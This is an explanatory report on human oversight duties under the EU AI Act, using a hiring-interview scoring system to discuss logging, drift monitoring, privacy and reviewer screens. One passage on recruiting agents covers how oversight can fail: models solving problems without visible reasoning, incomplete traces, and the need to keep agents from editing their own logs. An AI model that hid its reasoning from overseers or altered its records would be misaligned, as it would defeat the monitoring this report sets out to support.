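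Deployers must also make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that they control that data. For example, an employer that cannot choose an applicant's microphone can still choose the recording platform, and could include a sound check and a second attempt. This would prevent some errors that an overseer would otherwise have to catch.

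Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page requires them to describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks to those groups, given what the provider has told them
- how they will implement human oversight
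- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

These deployers send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something changes. In effect, they have to document how the provider's information applies to their own organisation, which Article 26 leaves them to work out.

Most private employers fall outside this duty, which covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A city council that used a product to score interviews would have to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain that bought the same product would not, although its applicants face the same risks. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s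 AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may scrutinise deployments more rigorously, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. The supermarket chain could use the six headings voluntarily. If data protection law obliges it to assess the impact of its data processing, Article 26(9) already requires it to draw on the provider's instructions.

### What applicants can find out

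Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses the system on them. After a decision, applicants have the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision affects the applicant legally or in a similarly significant way, and the applicant considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

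Explanations are fair to applicants and can also improve oversight. Applicants know things that no overseer does, such as that the connection dropped during their second answer. If they learn that their score came from a transcript, they have a reason to mention this. But the right to an explanation depends on the applicant asking, and an employer that keeps no record of how the manager used the score will have little to explain.

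### One clause, from the statute to the screen

Article 14(4)(a) covers the duty to enable overseers to detect and address anomalies in a single phrase, but implementing it in software requires at least five decisions. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues has questions about each. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The provider first defines an anomaly. It transcribes a set of test interviews by machine and by hand, scores both versions, and finds that the scores start to diverge when the machine gets more than 15% of the words wrong. It puts this limit in the instructions for use, along with the error rates for different groups of speakers. The checklist covers whether the instructions explain how to handle drops in accuracy, how much work that guidance involves, and whether the provider has checked with deployers that they can follow it.

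Next, the system must log the anomaly. Punzi and colleagues ask which patterns the provider treats as signs of risk, what numerical threshold triggers an entry, and what context the entry records, such as the input, the model version and the time. For one applicant, the log might record an estimated word error rate of 22% and the speech recogniser's version.

A log entry helps the hiring manager only once it appears on the screen. The checklist includes the questions of which anomalies overseers must be told about and how. Here, the manager sees a message beside the score that the transcript is unreliable, with advice to listen to the recording.

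The fourth decision is what must happen after that message, since the manager could dismiss it and carry on. One option raised in the questions is to freeze new decisions until a person has reviewed the case. The employer could block a rejection until the manager has listened to the answers and chosen to keep the score, set it aside or correct the transcript. With the warning tool from the earlier calculation, this review would be needed about 675 times a month.

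Finally, the system records who reviewed the interview, what they chose and why. The technician can count these records to see whether one version of the recogniser causes most of the problems, and the employer can use them if the applicant asks for an explanation. The checklist also covers what happens to cases already processed when someone halts the system. If the technician discovers on the 20th that an update on the 1st damaged the transcripts, the records show which applicants should be reviewed again.

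If the employer leaves out any of these steps, the rest lose most of their value. The manager never sees a logged error rate that has no warning attached, and soon gets used to dismissing warnings that come without a review task. Even all the steps together implement only part of the clause, which also mentions "unexpected performance". The employer still needs the random reassessments described earlier to catch failures that nobody foresaw.

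The checklist is a useful set of prompts, but there is no evidence yet that it improves oversight. Punzi and colleagues demonstrate it with a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation to future work.

### When the duties apply

The amending regulation postponed most of the duties described above. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 11, 13, 14, 26 and 27. These articles apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

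Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives. Applicants formally gained a right to an explanation sixteen months before providers have to supply much of the information behind it. It is unclear how much the right will help applicants in the meantime, because it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have also been postponed. An employer could therefore argue that its system does not count as high-risk yet.

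Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the standard is listed in the Official Journal of the EU, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission explains as putting the burden on authorities to prove that the product breaks the law. The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, including logging, transparency and human oversight.

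The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for that request, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

The standard that matters most for overseers is the European draft prEN 18229-3. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, says the standard will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency and human oversight. It is primarily for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The finished standard could specify what kinds of limits providers should disclose, but it is unlikely to give employers a word error rate above which a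 manager should stop trusting an interview score.

The European Commission's guidelines could come closer. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists plans for 2026, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements, separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, and a template for the fundamental rights assessment. The Commission has adopted its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, but these cover Article 50, which sets out separate duties to disclose the use of AI. Employers should check for final versions of the others before they settle their procedures.

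In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time by the postponement. She is largely right about oversight, since a provider preparing for December 2027 faces the same list of five abilities as before. The extra time is still useful if the standard and the guidelines arrive early enough for providers to build to them.

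### The GDPR and South Korea's AI Basic Act

*Translational model for Human Oversight measures* quotes Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which guarantees people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest an automated decision. The article applies to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected has to invoke these rights, usually after the decision, whereas the AI Act requires an overseer to be in place before anyone complains. Article 22(3) also does not specify what the human who intervenes must know.

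In the hiring example, Article 22 would apply if the employer let the system reject everyone who scored below 40. It is less clear that it applies when a manager makes each decision after seeing the score, although EDPS would count the decision as automated if the manager merely deferred to the score. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty because it covers any decision the deployer bases on the output. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact for this reason, and because it covers only high-risk systems.

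South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the AI Act in approach. It treats AI used for recruitment decisions as "high-impact" and requires the businesses responsible to manage risks, arrange human supervision, plan how to explain results and keep records of what they did. It has no counterpart to the five abilities in Article 14(4) and leaves much of the detail to the science ministry. A company that sells the interview tool in both markets could therefore adapt its European supervision arrangements for Korea more easily than it could adapt Korean ones for Europe.

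### Are the duties too vague to build from?

Punzi and colleagues complain that the Act imposes detailed obligations with limited operational guidance, and their own 488-question checklist illustrates the problem. They ask for the numerical threshold that marks a risky event, but their examples are a confidence score below x and a false-positive rate above y. A developer cannot learn from the Act or the checklist whether an estimated word error rate of 22% is an anomaly, so one provider could warn managers at 10% and another at 30%, and both could claim to comply.

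The best reply is in Article 14 itself, which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". Any number that lawmakers wrote into the Act would be wrong for most of the systems it covers. An insulin pump may have to raise an alarm within minutes, while an alert to a hiring manager can often wait until the next day. Even within hiring, an error rate that makes no difference to a twenty-minute interview could ruin a three-sentence answer.

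That is a good argument against fixing the number in law, but lawmakers could still specify who chooses it, what evidence that choice requires and who must be told about it. They set an exact number in Article 14(5), which generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

On this test, the objection is weaker for providers than for deployers. Article 13 requires providers to state a level of accuracy, the metrics behind it and the known circumstances that affect it, which is enough for them to start writing the instructions. Employers have only the requirements of competence, training, authority and support to go on, and a standard written mainly for providers will not add much. Raposo's remedy, a less demanding law, would not help employers either, because a lighter duty would still be unclear. Until the Commission's guidelines on deployers'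 obligations fill the gap, employers can use the purchase contract. It can specify the error rate at which scores become unreliable, oblige the provider to show the test behind that figure, and require a warning that reaches the hiring manager before a rejection goes out.

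## What the running system must record and measure

A contract can require a warning to reach the hiring manager before a rejection goes out. If the applicant later complains, the employer needs logs that show whether the warning appeared and what the manager did about it. The technician needs the same logs to find faults that affect many applicants.

### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose an applicant complains in June that the system misheard her in March. The manager who rejected her has handled hundreds of interviews since and remembers nothing about hers. A compliance officer could reconstruct the decision from a record like this one, whose values are illustrative:

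| Field | Recorded value | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Interview 3117, scored on 4 March at 14:02 UTC | Which other entries belong to this decision, and in what order |
| Input | Link to a 20-minute recording with poor audio | What the system had to work with |
| Output | Transcript, and a score of 41 | What the system produced from it |
| Versions | Speech recogniser 5.2, scoring model 3.1, warning threshold 15% | Whether an update or a new setting played a part |
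| Confidence | Estimated word error rate of 22% | Whether there was reason for doubt at the time |
| Display | Warning on screen at 14:30 | What the manager could have known |
| Human action | Played 40 seconds of the recording, kept the score, sent a rejection at 14:33 | Whether anyone checked |
| Reason | "Answers too short" | Why the manager agreed with the score |

Together, the manager's reason, the estimated error rate and the 40 seconds of playback suggest that the manager relied on a transcript with words missing, though the reason looks sound on its own.

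The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes similar components. A log entry can have a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event.

The officer needs the configuration as well as the model version. If somebody raises the warning threshold from 15% to 25%, an interview with an estimated error rate of 22% no longer triggers a warning, even though the model hasn't changed. The confidence figure also needs a label, because an officer could easily mistake an estimated word error rate, which describes the transcript, for the chance that the score is wrong.

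If the software requires a reason only when a manager overrides a score, accepting the score is quicker, which encourages automation bias. Requiring a reason either way removes that difference but takes more of the manager's time. The technician can count reasons more easily if managers pick them from a short list, but managers also need a text box for problems nobody anticipated.

Several programs may contribute to the record, so their clocks have to agree. If the scoring module logs in UTC and the email system in local time, a rejection can appear to precede the score. The record also has to include missing actions. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, in the version listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. If a rejection were sent without anyone opening the recording, the failure to open it would be an event.

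### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. They must also cover events relevant to the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use.

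The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of hiring software have no such list, and *Record keeping*, an engineering guide, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider could therefore log every score but not what the manager did with it, particularly if the manager records decisions in another program. The employer would then have to match the scores to the decisions.

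Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu; European Commission).

Keeping logs for six months can be too short. If an update damages transcripts from 1 January and the technician finds out on 1 September, an employer that deletes logs after six months has already lost those from January and February. At 5,000 interviews a month, it can no longer identify which of the 10,000 people interviewed in those two months were affected.

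The words "under their control" matter if the scoring module runs on the provider's servers, because the employer may then hold only the records of its own managers' decisions and need a contractual right to the rest. Even a company with its own logs may struggle to use them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the relevant AI systems. An employer can test this by asking someone to retrieve the complete record of one decision from five months ago.

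### What the draft standards add

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log events in AI systems generally, and prEN 18229-1 refers to it and adds what the AI Act requires. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that prEN 18229-1 provides the mapping to the Act that creates a presumption of conformity.

According to the European Parliament briefing, neither had become a published European standard by October 2026. prEN 18229-1 went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by early June. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target for making the AI Act standards available. The catalogue entries now give planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European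 version of ISO/IEC 24970. Those dates would leave hiring-software providers about six months before the logging duties apply on 2 December 2027, and the contents of the standards could still change.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 groups the triggers for logging into three categories: events in operation, such as software errors and unusual inputs; automated monitoring, which might detect drift or unwanted bias; and human oversight. The provider must justify its choice of events to log in the technical documentation, recommend how often to monitor them, and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. The draft also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing what to log.

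VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association, says logs must capture error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and any escalation. These records would help an engineer whose software has crashed, but a speech recogniser that turns "managed" into "damaged" has not crashed and produces no error code. The system can log a doubtful transcript only if the provider has defined it as an event.

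prEN 18229-1 ties logging to risk. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to plan for logs that last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. That could mean more than six months for a job applicant who learns of a fault late.

The draft's definition of traceability is less useful to overseers. For Article 12, it means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked as the version sold and within its intended purpose. A system could meet that definition without recording the manager's reason. A separate clause in the draft covers events that help deployers monitor the system, so an employer should ask the provider how it has implemented that clause as well.

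### Turning logs into cues for the technician

Individual entries seldom reveal a fault that affects many applicants. The technician has to combine them into measures, decide how much each measure normally varies, and investigate when one varies more than that.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. Input drift is easier to detect because detecting it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the share of recordings with poor audio rises from 10% to 25% after the employer changes its recording platform, the change appears in the logs within days. Finding out whether the scores have become less accurate requires someone to reassess interviews.

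A change in the average score can also be a sign of a fault. Suppose scores average 55 with a standard deviation of 15, and the system handles about 227 interviews each working day. The daily average then has a standard error of 15/√227, or about 1 point. An alarm set three standard errors below the average, at 52, would go off by chance on roughly one day in 740. A change in the mix of vacancies can also push the average below 52, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

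An overall average can hide a serious problem. Suppose an update lowers the scores of one-sixth of the applicants by 6 points. The overall average falls by only 1 point, too little to trigger the daily alarm reliably. To see the problem, the technician has to look at the affected group separately. Over a week, that group has about 190 interviews and its average has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a 6-point fall stands out clearly.

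Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a warning tool gives 600 interviews a 10% chance of serious error, about 60 of them should have one. Calibration also needs to be measured by group. If 35 of 500 interviews with native speakers (7%) and 25 of 100 with non-native speakers (25%) had serious errors, the 10% figure would be right overall, but a manager who trusted it would underestimate the risk for non-native speakers.

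Error rates by subgroup require the most work, because somebody has to verify each case by listening to the interview, scoring it independently and comparing the results. Suppose the system seriously mis-scores 4% of native speakers and 10% of non-native speakers. If non-native speakers make up one-sixth of applicants, this gives the 5% overall rate in the running example. The usual approximation for the number of verified cases needed in each group is

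n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% significance level, meaning that a test would report a gap one time in twenty if there were none. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The result is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0384 + 0.0900) / 0.06² ≈ 280

A hiring manager with 100 applicants a month sees about 17 non-native speakers and would need nearly a year and a half to see 280 of them. In a typical month, even a manager who recognised every error would find about three among the native speakers and two among the non-native speakers. Those numbers look like chance, so no single reviewer, however conscientious, can see the gap between the two groups.

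The technician can find it within a month by drawing 280 interviews at random from each group, though verifying all 560 at 20 minutes each takes about 187 hours, more than a month's work for one person. Drawing from all applicants without regard to group would take about 1,680 interviews to include 280 non-native speakers. Because the equal split overrepresents non-native speakers, the sample's combined error rate would be 7%, and the technician has to weight the groups by their real size to recover the true 5%.

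Smaller gaps require far more verified cases to detect. Distinguishing 4% from 7% takes about 900 per group. Even if the groups had identical error rates, 52 weekly tests at the 5% level would produce between two and three false alarms a year on average. The employer can use a stricter threshold for routine checks and confirm any apparent gap with a fresh sample.

Measuring transcription errors takes less work than verifying scores. If word error rates average 10% in one group and 18% in the other, with a standard deviation of 8 points in each, fewer than 20 hand-checked transcripts per group are enough to detect the difference. The technician could check transcripts every month and verify scores less often. But Hickman, Langer and colleagues found in their mock interviews that biased transcription doesn't always lead to biased scores, so the technician can use transcript checks to decide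 where to look, but not to replace verified scores.

### Why organisations find monitoring difficult

These calculations require connecting each recording to its transcript, score and final decision, which many organisations would struggle to do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' accounts of such problems. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

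The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from industry and universities. They also reviewed 87 papers, having started with 23 and followed citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report divides monitoring into six categories, to which the hiring examples here are additions:

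- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended, for example whether transcripts have become less accurate.
- **Operational:** whether the service is consistent, for example whether transcription fails at busy times.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are good, for example whether managers understand the warnings.
- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse, for example by applicants who learn phrases that inflate the score.
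- **Compliance:** whether the system meets laws and standards, for example whether applicants receive notice of its use.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether the system promotes human flourishing, for example whether a popular tool shuts the same people out of many jobs.

Fragmented logging was one of the obstacles, because engineers find it hard to collect and combine logs from components that run in separate places. In hiring, the video platform, speech recogniser, scoring module and applicant database might each use a different identifier for the same person. A shared case number is much easier to add when an employer buys the system than afterwards.

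Participants also complained about weak information sharing. Developers may not know how customers use their models unless deployers tell them, while deployers know little about outside suppliers' products. Trade secrets, legal exposure and privacy promises to business customers discourage disclosure. Even companies willing to share lack common rules, since each incident database applies its own criteria. An employer that finds a fault therefore needs an agreed way to report it to the provider or an authority.

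Measurement is also difficult because the correct answers needed to check outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants found drift hard to detect and wanted baselines and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. Some use is never logged, for instance when employees put work queries into personal AI accounts.

The report is good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. It could also reflect who attended. The report is mainly about generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other types of AI.

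### When the system is an agent

An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal and uses tools such as databases, calendars and email. Suppose the employer replaces its scoring tool with a recruiting agent, and a manager asks it to invite the best 10 of 80 applicants. The agent retrieves the recordings, requests scores, ranks the applicants, checks the manager's calendar and sends invitations through an outside booking service.

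When one applicant hears nothing, a log of final outputs shows only that she was not in the top ten. A trace, a linked record of every step in a task, could show that the scoring module timed out on her interview and that the agent treated the missing score as zero. Each entry carries the identifiers of the task and of the step that led to it, so the compliance officer can work back from the missing invitation to the timeout.

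The trace must include what each tool returned at the time. Rao and colleagues note that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results, so running the task again might not reproduce the fault. Gaps in the trace also become more likely as the number of steps grows. If the system records each of 20 steps with 98% reliability, and failures are independent, only about two-thirds of traces will be complete.

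Overseers also need to know which agent acted and for whom. If the agent uses the manager's login, its emails appear in the logs as the manager's. Giving the agent a separate identity and recording whom it represents avoids this. Standard identifiers for agents do not exist yet. Rao and colleagues mention a proposal to give agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for giving one program permission to use another.

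The log should record the permissions in force at each step, together with any human approval. For example, an administrator might let the agent draft invitations from Monday but not send them until Friday. If the agent sent one on Wednesday, a reviewer checking later would need Wednesday's settings to see the breach, because the current settings allow sending.

The invitation creates another gap in the record because it leaves the employer's systems. The employer can log its request to the booking service, but only the service can record whether it delivered the message or changed the time. The employer can include the task identifier in the request, ask for a receipt with the same identifier, and secure access to the service's logs by contract. Without these measures, the trace ends at the request, even though the applicant's problem may have started in the booking service.

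The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An overseer who reads only an agent's written reasoning may therefore miss what led to an action, so records of tool calls, results and permissions become more important. The agent should not be able to edit those records, which is easier to ensure when the logging component is external to the AI system, as ISO/IEC allows.

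### Full records and privacy

After six months, an employer that keeps everything has 30,000 interview recordings containing applicants' faces, voices and answers. Each recording might help an applicant who complains, but a leak would expose every applicant. Removing names gives limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and activity details can identify the people who use an agent. Applicants may also be identifiable without their names when a vacancy has only three of them.

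The subgroup check also needs data on which groups applicants belong to, and some of that data may be sensitive. The AI Act's new Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data against bias, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, deployers may rely on it only to prevent risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, or unlawful discrimination. According to Cuatrecasas, the organisation may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the purpose, and must restrict its reuse, keep it secure and delete it once the bias is corrected.

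Deletion protects applicants but makes it harder to notice if the bias returns. An employer could keep the totals for each group, delete the individual labels, and collect new labels for a later check if it can justify doing so. It could also start with less sensitive information, for instance by comparing good and poor recordings, which requires no data about ethnic origin and may reveal the fault directly.

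One compromise is to keep the recordings out of the log. The log holds a link to each recording and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, while the recording itself sits in a separate store with tighter access. The employer can then delete the recording sooner than the score, versions and manager's action. Once the recording is gone, the employer can still tell which applicants a faulty update affected, but it can't reassess their answers and would have to invite them to a new interview.

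The purpose of each record can determine how long the employer keeps it. The technician's comparison requires 560 recordings, but after verification the employer needs only the results. A complaint needs the applicant's own recording, whether or not it was in the sample. It therefore makes sense to keep every recording until the time for complaints has passed, suspend deletion when someone complains or the technician suspects a fault, and delete the others on schedule. This protects privacy less than immediate deletion, but immediate deletion would leave the rejected applicant unable to prove that the system misheard her.

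Access can differ by role too. The manager needs the recordings for their own vacancy, the technician mostly needs group totals, and the compliance officer needs the full record of a disputed case. According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, an organisation's rules should determine who can read, write or delete logs, and outsiders may have access only if they can keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

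The logs also record how managers work. Playback times can show that a manager rejected someone after 40 seconds, but an employer could also use them to rank staff. Managers who knew this might leave recordings playing while they did something else, and the times would no longer show who had listened. The employer can reduce this risk by using individual playback times only to investigate complaints and suspected faults, and by telling managers so in advance.

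## What the person reviewing outputs must see

A log can record that a warning was on the screen at 14:30, but whether it helped depends on what else the manager could see and how long they had to look. A screen for reviewing interview scores could display the recording, the transcript, a confidence estimate, an explanation, warnings, the system's known limits and similar earlier cases. Each of these supports a particular judgement but can also mislead the manager.

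### Reviewing without redoing the work

Experts who oversee an AI doing their job tend to go back to doing the job themselves. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people who had graded university work in computer science or psychology checked the marks an AI model had given to student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

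In a second session, each of the four groups designed a paper prototype of a better screen. One participant said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button for finishing the task. All four added ways to sort or group the answers so that overseers could concentrate on, for example, unusual answers or students just below the pass mark.

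The workshops are a good source of ideas, but the researchers did not test whether the prototypes help people find errors, and some features might make errors harder to find. Two groups gave the AI a human or animal character to make the work more sociable, which the researchers warn could lead to bias and over-reliance. Leaving out the accept button is harder in hiring, because the manager has to decide on every applicant. The employer can still separate that decision from the check on the score. For example, a manager might decide on 100 applicants in a month but check the scores of only 14.

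### When to doubt a reliable system

People working with a highly accurate AI system often do better than they would alone, but worse than the system would without them. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, drawing on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues on highly reliable decision aids. The article suggests that people underestimate the system's accuracy, trust human judgement more than a machine's and need to feel useful. It argues that reviewers need some sign of when to rely on the system and when to doubt it, and does not recommend removing them.

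In the running example, such a warning can greatly increase the share of overrides that are justified. Suppose that hiring managers recognise 70% of seriously wrong scores and wrongly doubt 20% of sound ones. If they review all 5,000 interviews without warnings, they override 175 wrong scores and 950 sound ones, so only 16% of their overrides are justified. If they apply the same judgement only to the interviews that the warning tool flags, 60% are justified, although they catch 35 fewer wrong scores. The share rises because wrong scores are more common among the flagged interviews.

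The harm from the unjustified overrides depends on how well managers assess applicants on their own. Employers rarely get feedback on those assessments, so they cannot assume that the pattern in medical studies holds for their managers.

### Recording, transcript or summary

The recording helps the manager judge whether the score fits what the applicant said. But it takes 20 minutes to play and reveals the applicant's accent and appearance, which may trigger the manager's own prejudices.

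The transcript is quicker to read, but the score is also based on it. If the software has lost half of an answer, the manager will find the answer thin and conclude that the low score is right. Amin (2026) models this mistake, called correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI recommendation as independent of their own information even though both rest on shared evidence.

Suppose the manager initially thinks an applicant is equally likely to be weak or strong, and a weak applicant is four times as likely as a strong one to produce a transcript this thin. The transcript raises the probability that the applicant is weak to 80%. If the manager then counts the low score as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the score adds no information beyond the transcript, the correct probability is still 80%, or lower if the audio was poor.

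The screen can also condense the answers into a summary, a kind of choice that researchers such as Narayanan and Feigh (2026, cited by Gaube and colleagues) call information abstraction. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) compared condensed ("gist") feedback with verbatim feedback from a tool that helps people search for information. People decided more accurately and confidently with the tool, especially when uncertainty was high. People who received gist feedback combined information more efficiently, while verbatim feedback led people to explore more.

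The result is only a hint, because searching for information is a different task from overseeing a score. It suggests showing the manager a summary in routine cases and the applicant's own words in doubtful ones. To save time in doubtful cases, the software can mark the passages that were hard to transcribe and link each to the matching moment in the recording, so that the manager can listen to three minutes instead of twenty.

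### Confidence and known limits

A confidence estimate helps an overseer decide where to look first. One participant in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* wanted to begin with the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". But overseers may then never look at mistakes the AI was confident about, such as an accurate transcript filed under the wrong applicant's name.

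According to In-Mind, people often struggle to use percentages and may find categories such as low, medium and high more intuitive. But categories hide differences. If the limit is a 15% word error rate, interviews with estimated rates of 3% and 14% could both appear as "high confidence", although the second is just under the limit. Showing the category first, with the figure one click away, avoids most of this problem.

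A statement of known limits covers a whole class of outputs, unlike a confidence estimate, which covers only one. It helps the manager judge whether an applicant falls outside the conditions in which the system works well. In-Mind suggests that systems should communicate what they are good at and where they struggle. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) found that gaps in people's information about an AI system harmed its adoption, and that even partial disclosure could make decisions more efficient.

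Warnings about known limits lose their value when they appear on every screen. A manager who reads "scores may be unreliable when audio is poor" 100 times a month, mostly on recordings that are fine, will stop reading it. The warning is more useful if it appears only when the audio is poor. Even then, it could suggest that the system has no other weaknesses, so the screen should not present its list of limits as complete.

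### Do explanations make oversight effective?

Explanations appeal to designers because a person who sees why a system produced an output should be able to spot a bad reason. Some research supports this. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and an experiment in which explanations were more valuable for difficult tasks. It adds that the benefit often depends on the type of explanation. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from correct AI advice on X-rays that came with an explanation.

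The benefit of explanations is much less certain when the advice is wrong, which is when oversight matters. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice in a personnel selection task.

Misleading AI predictions can impair even trained professionals' performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients on a scale of 1 to 10. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding AI-generated annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

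The earlier experiment with hiring and lending professionals by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows what can happen when an explanation openly displays a discriminatory reason. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out.

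Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. For each applicant, the AI groups saw an overall grade and a row of pluses or minuses beside each characteristic, so the generic version could display two pluses for "male" and two minuses for "female". The researchers told these participants that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate.

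The professionals were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version led them to discriminate against women and also shifted their choices against Italians. But participants did not always follow the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias.

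Everyone who had AI support also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. It does show that people may act on a discriminatory reason even when it is visible and comes with a warning. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An explanation that displays a minus beside "female" is of little use for oversight unless the overseer knows that the minus is a reason to reject the grade.

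Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often confuse how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. Suppose a system's yes-or-no advice is correct 95% of the time, and an explanation makes people accept 90% of both right and wrong advice instead of 80%. People now reject only 10% of the wrong advice instead of 20%, but the share of correct decisions rises from 77% to 86%. A study that measured only average accuracy would count the explanation as a success.

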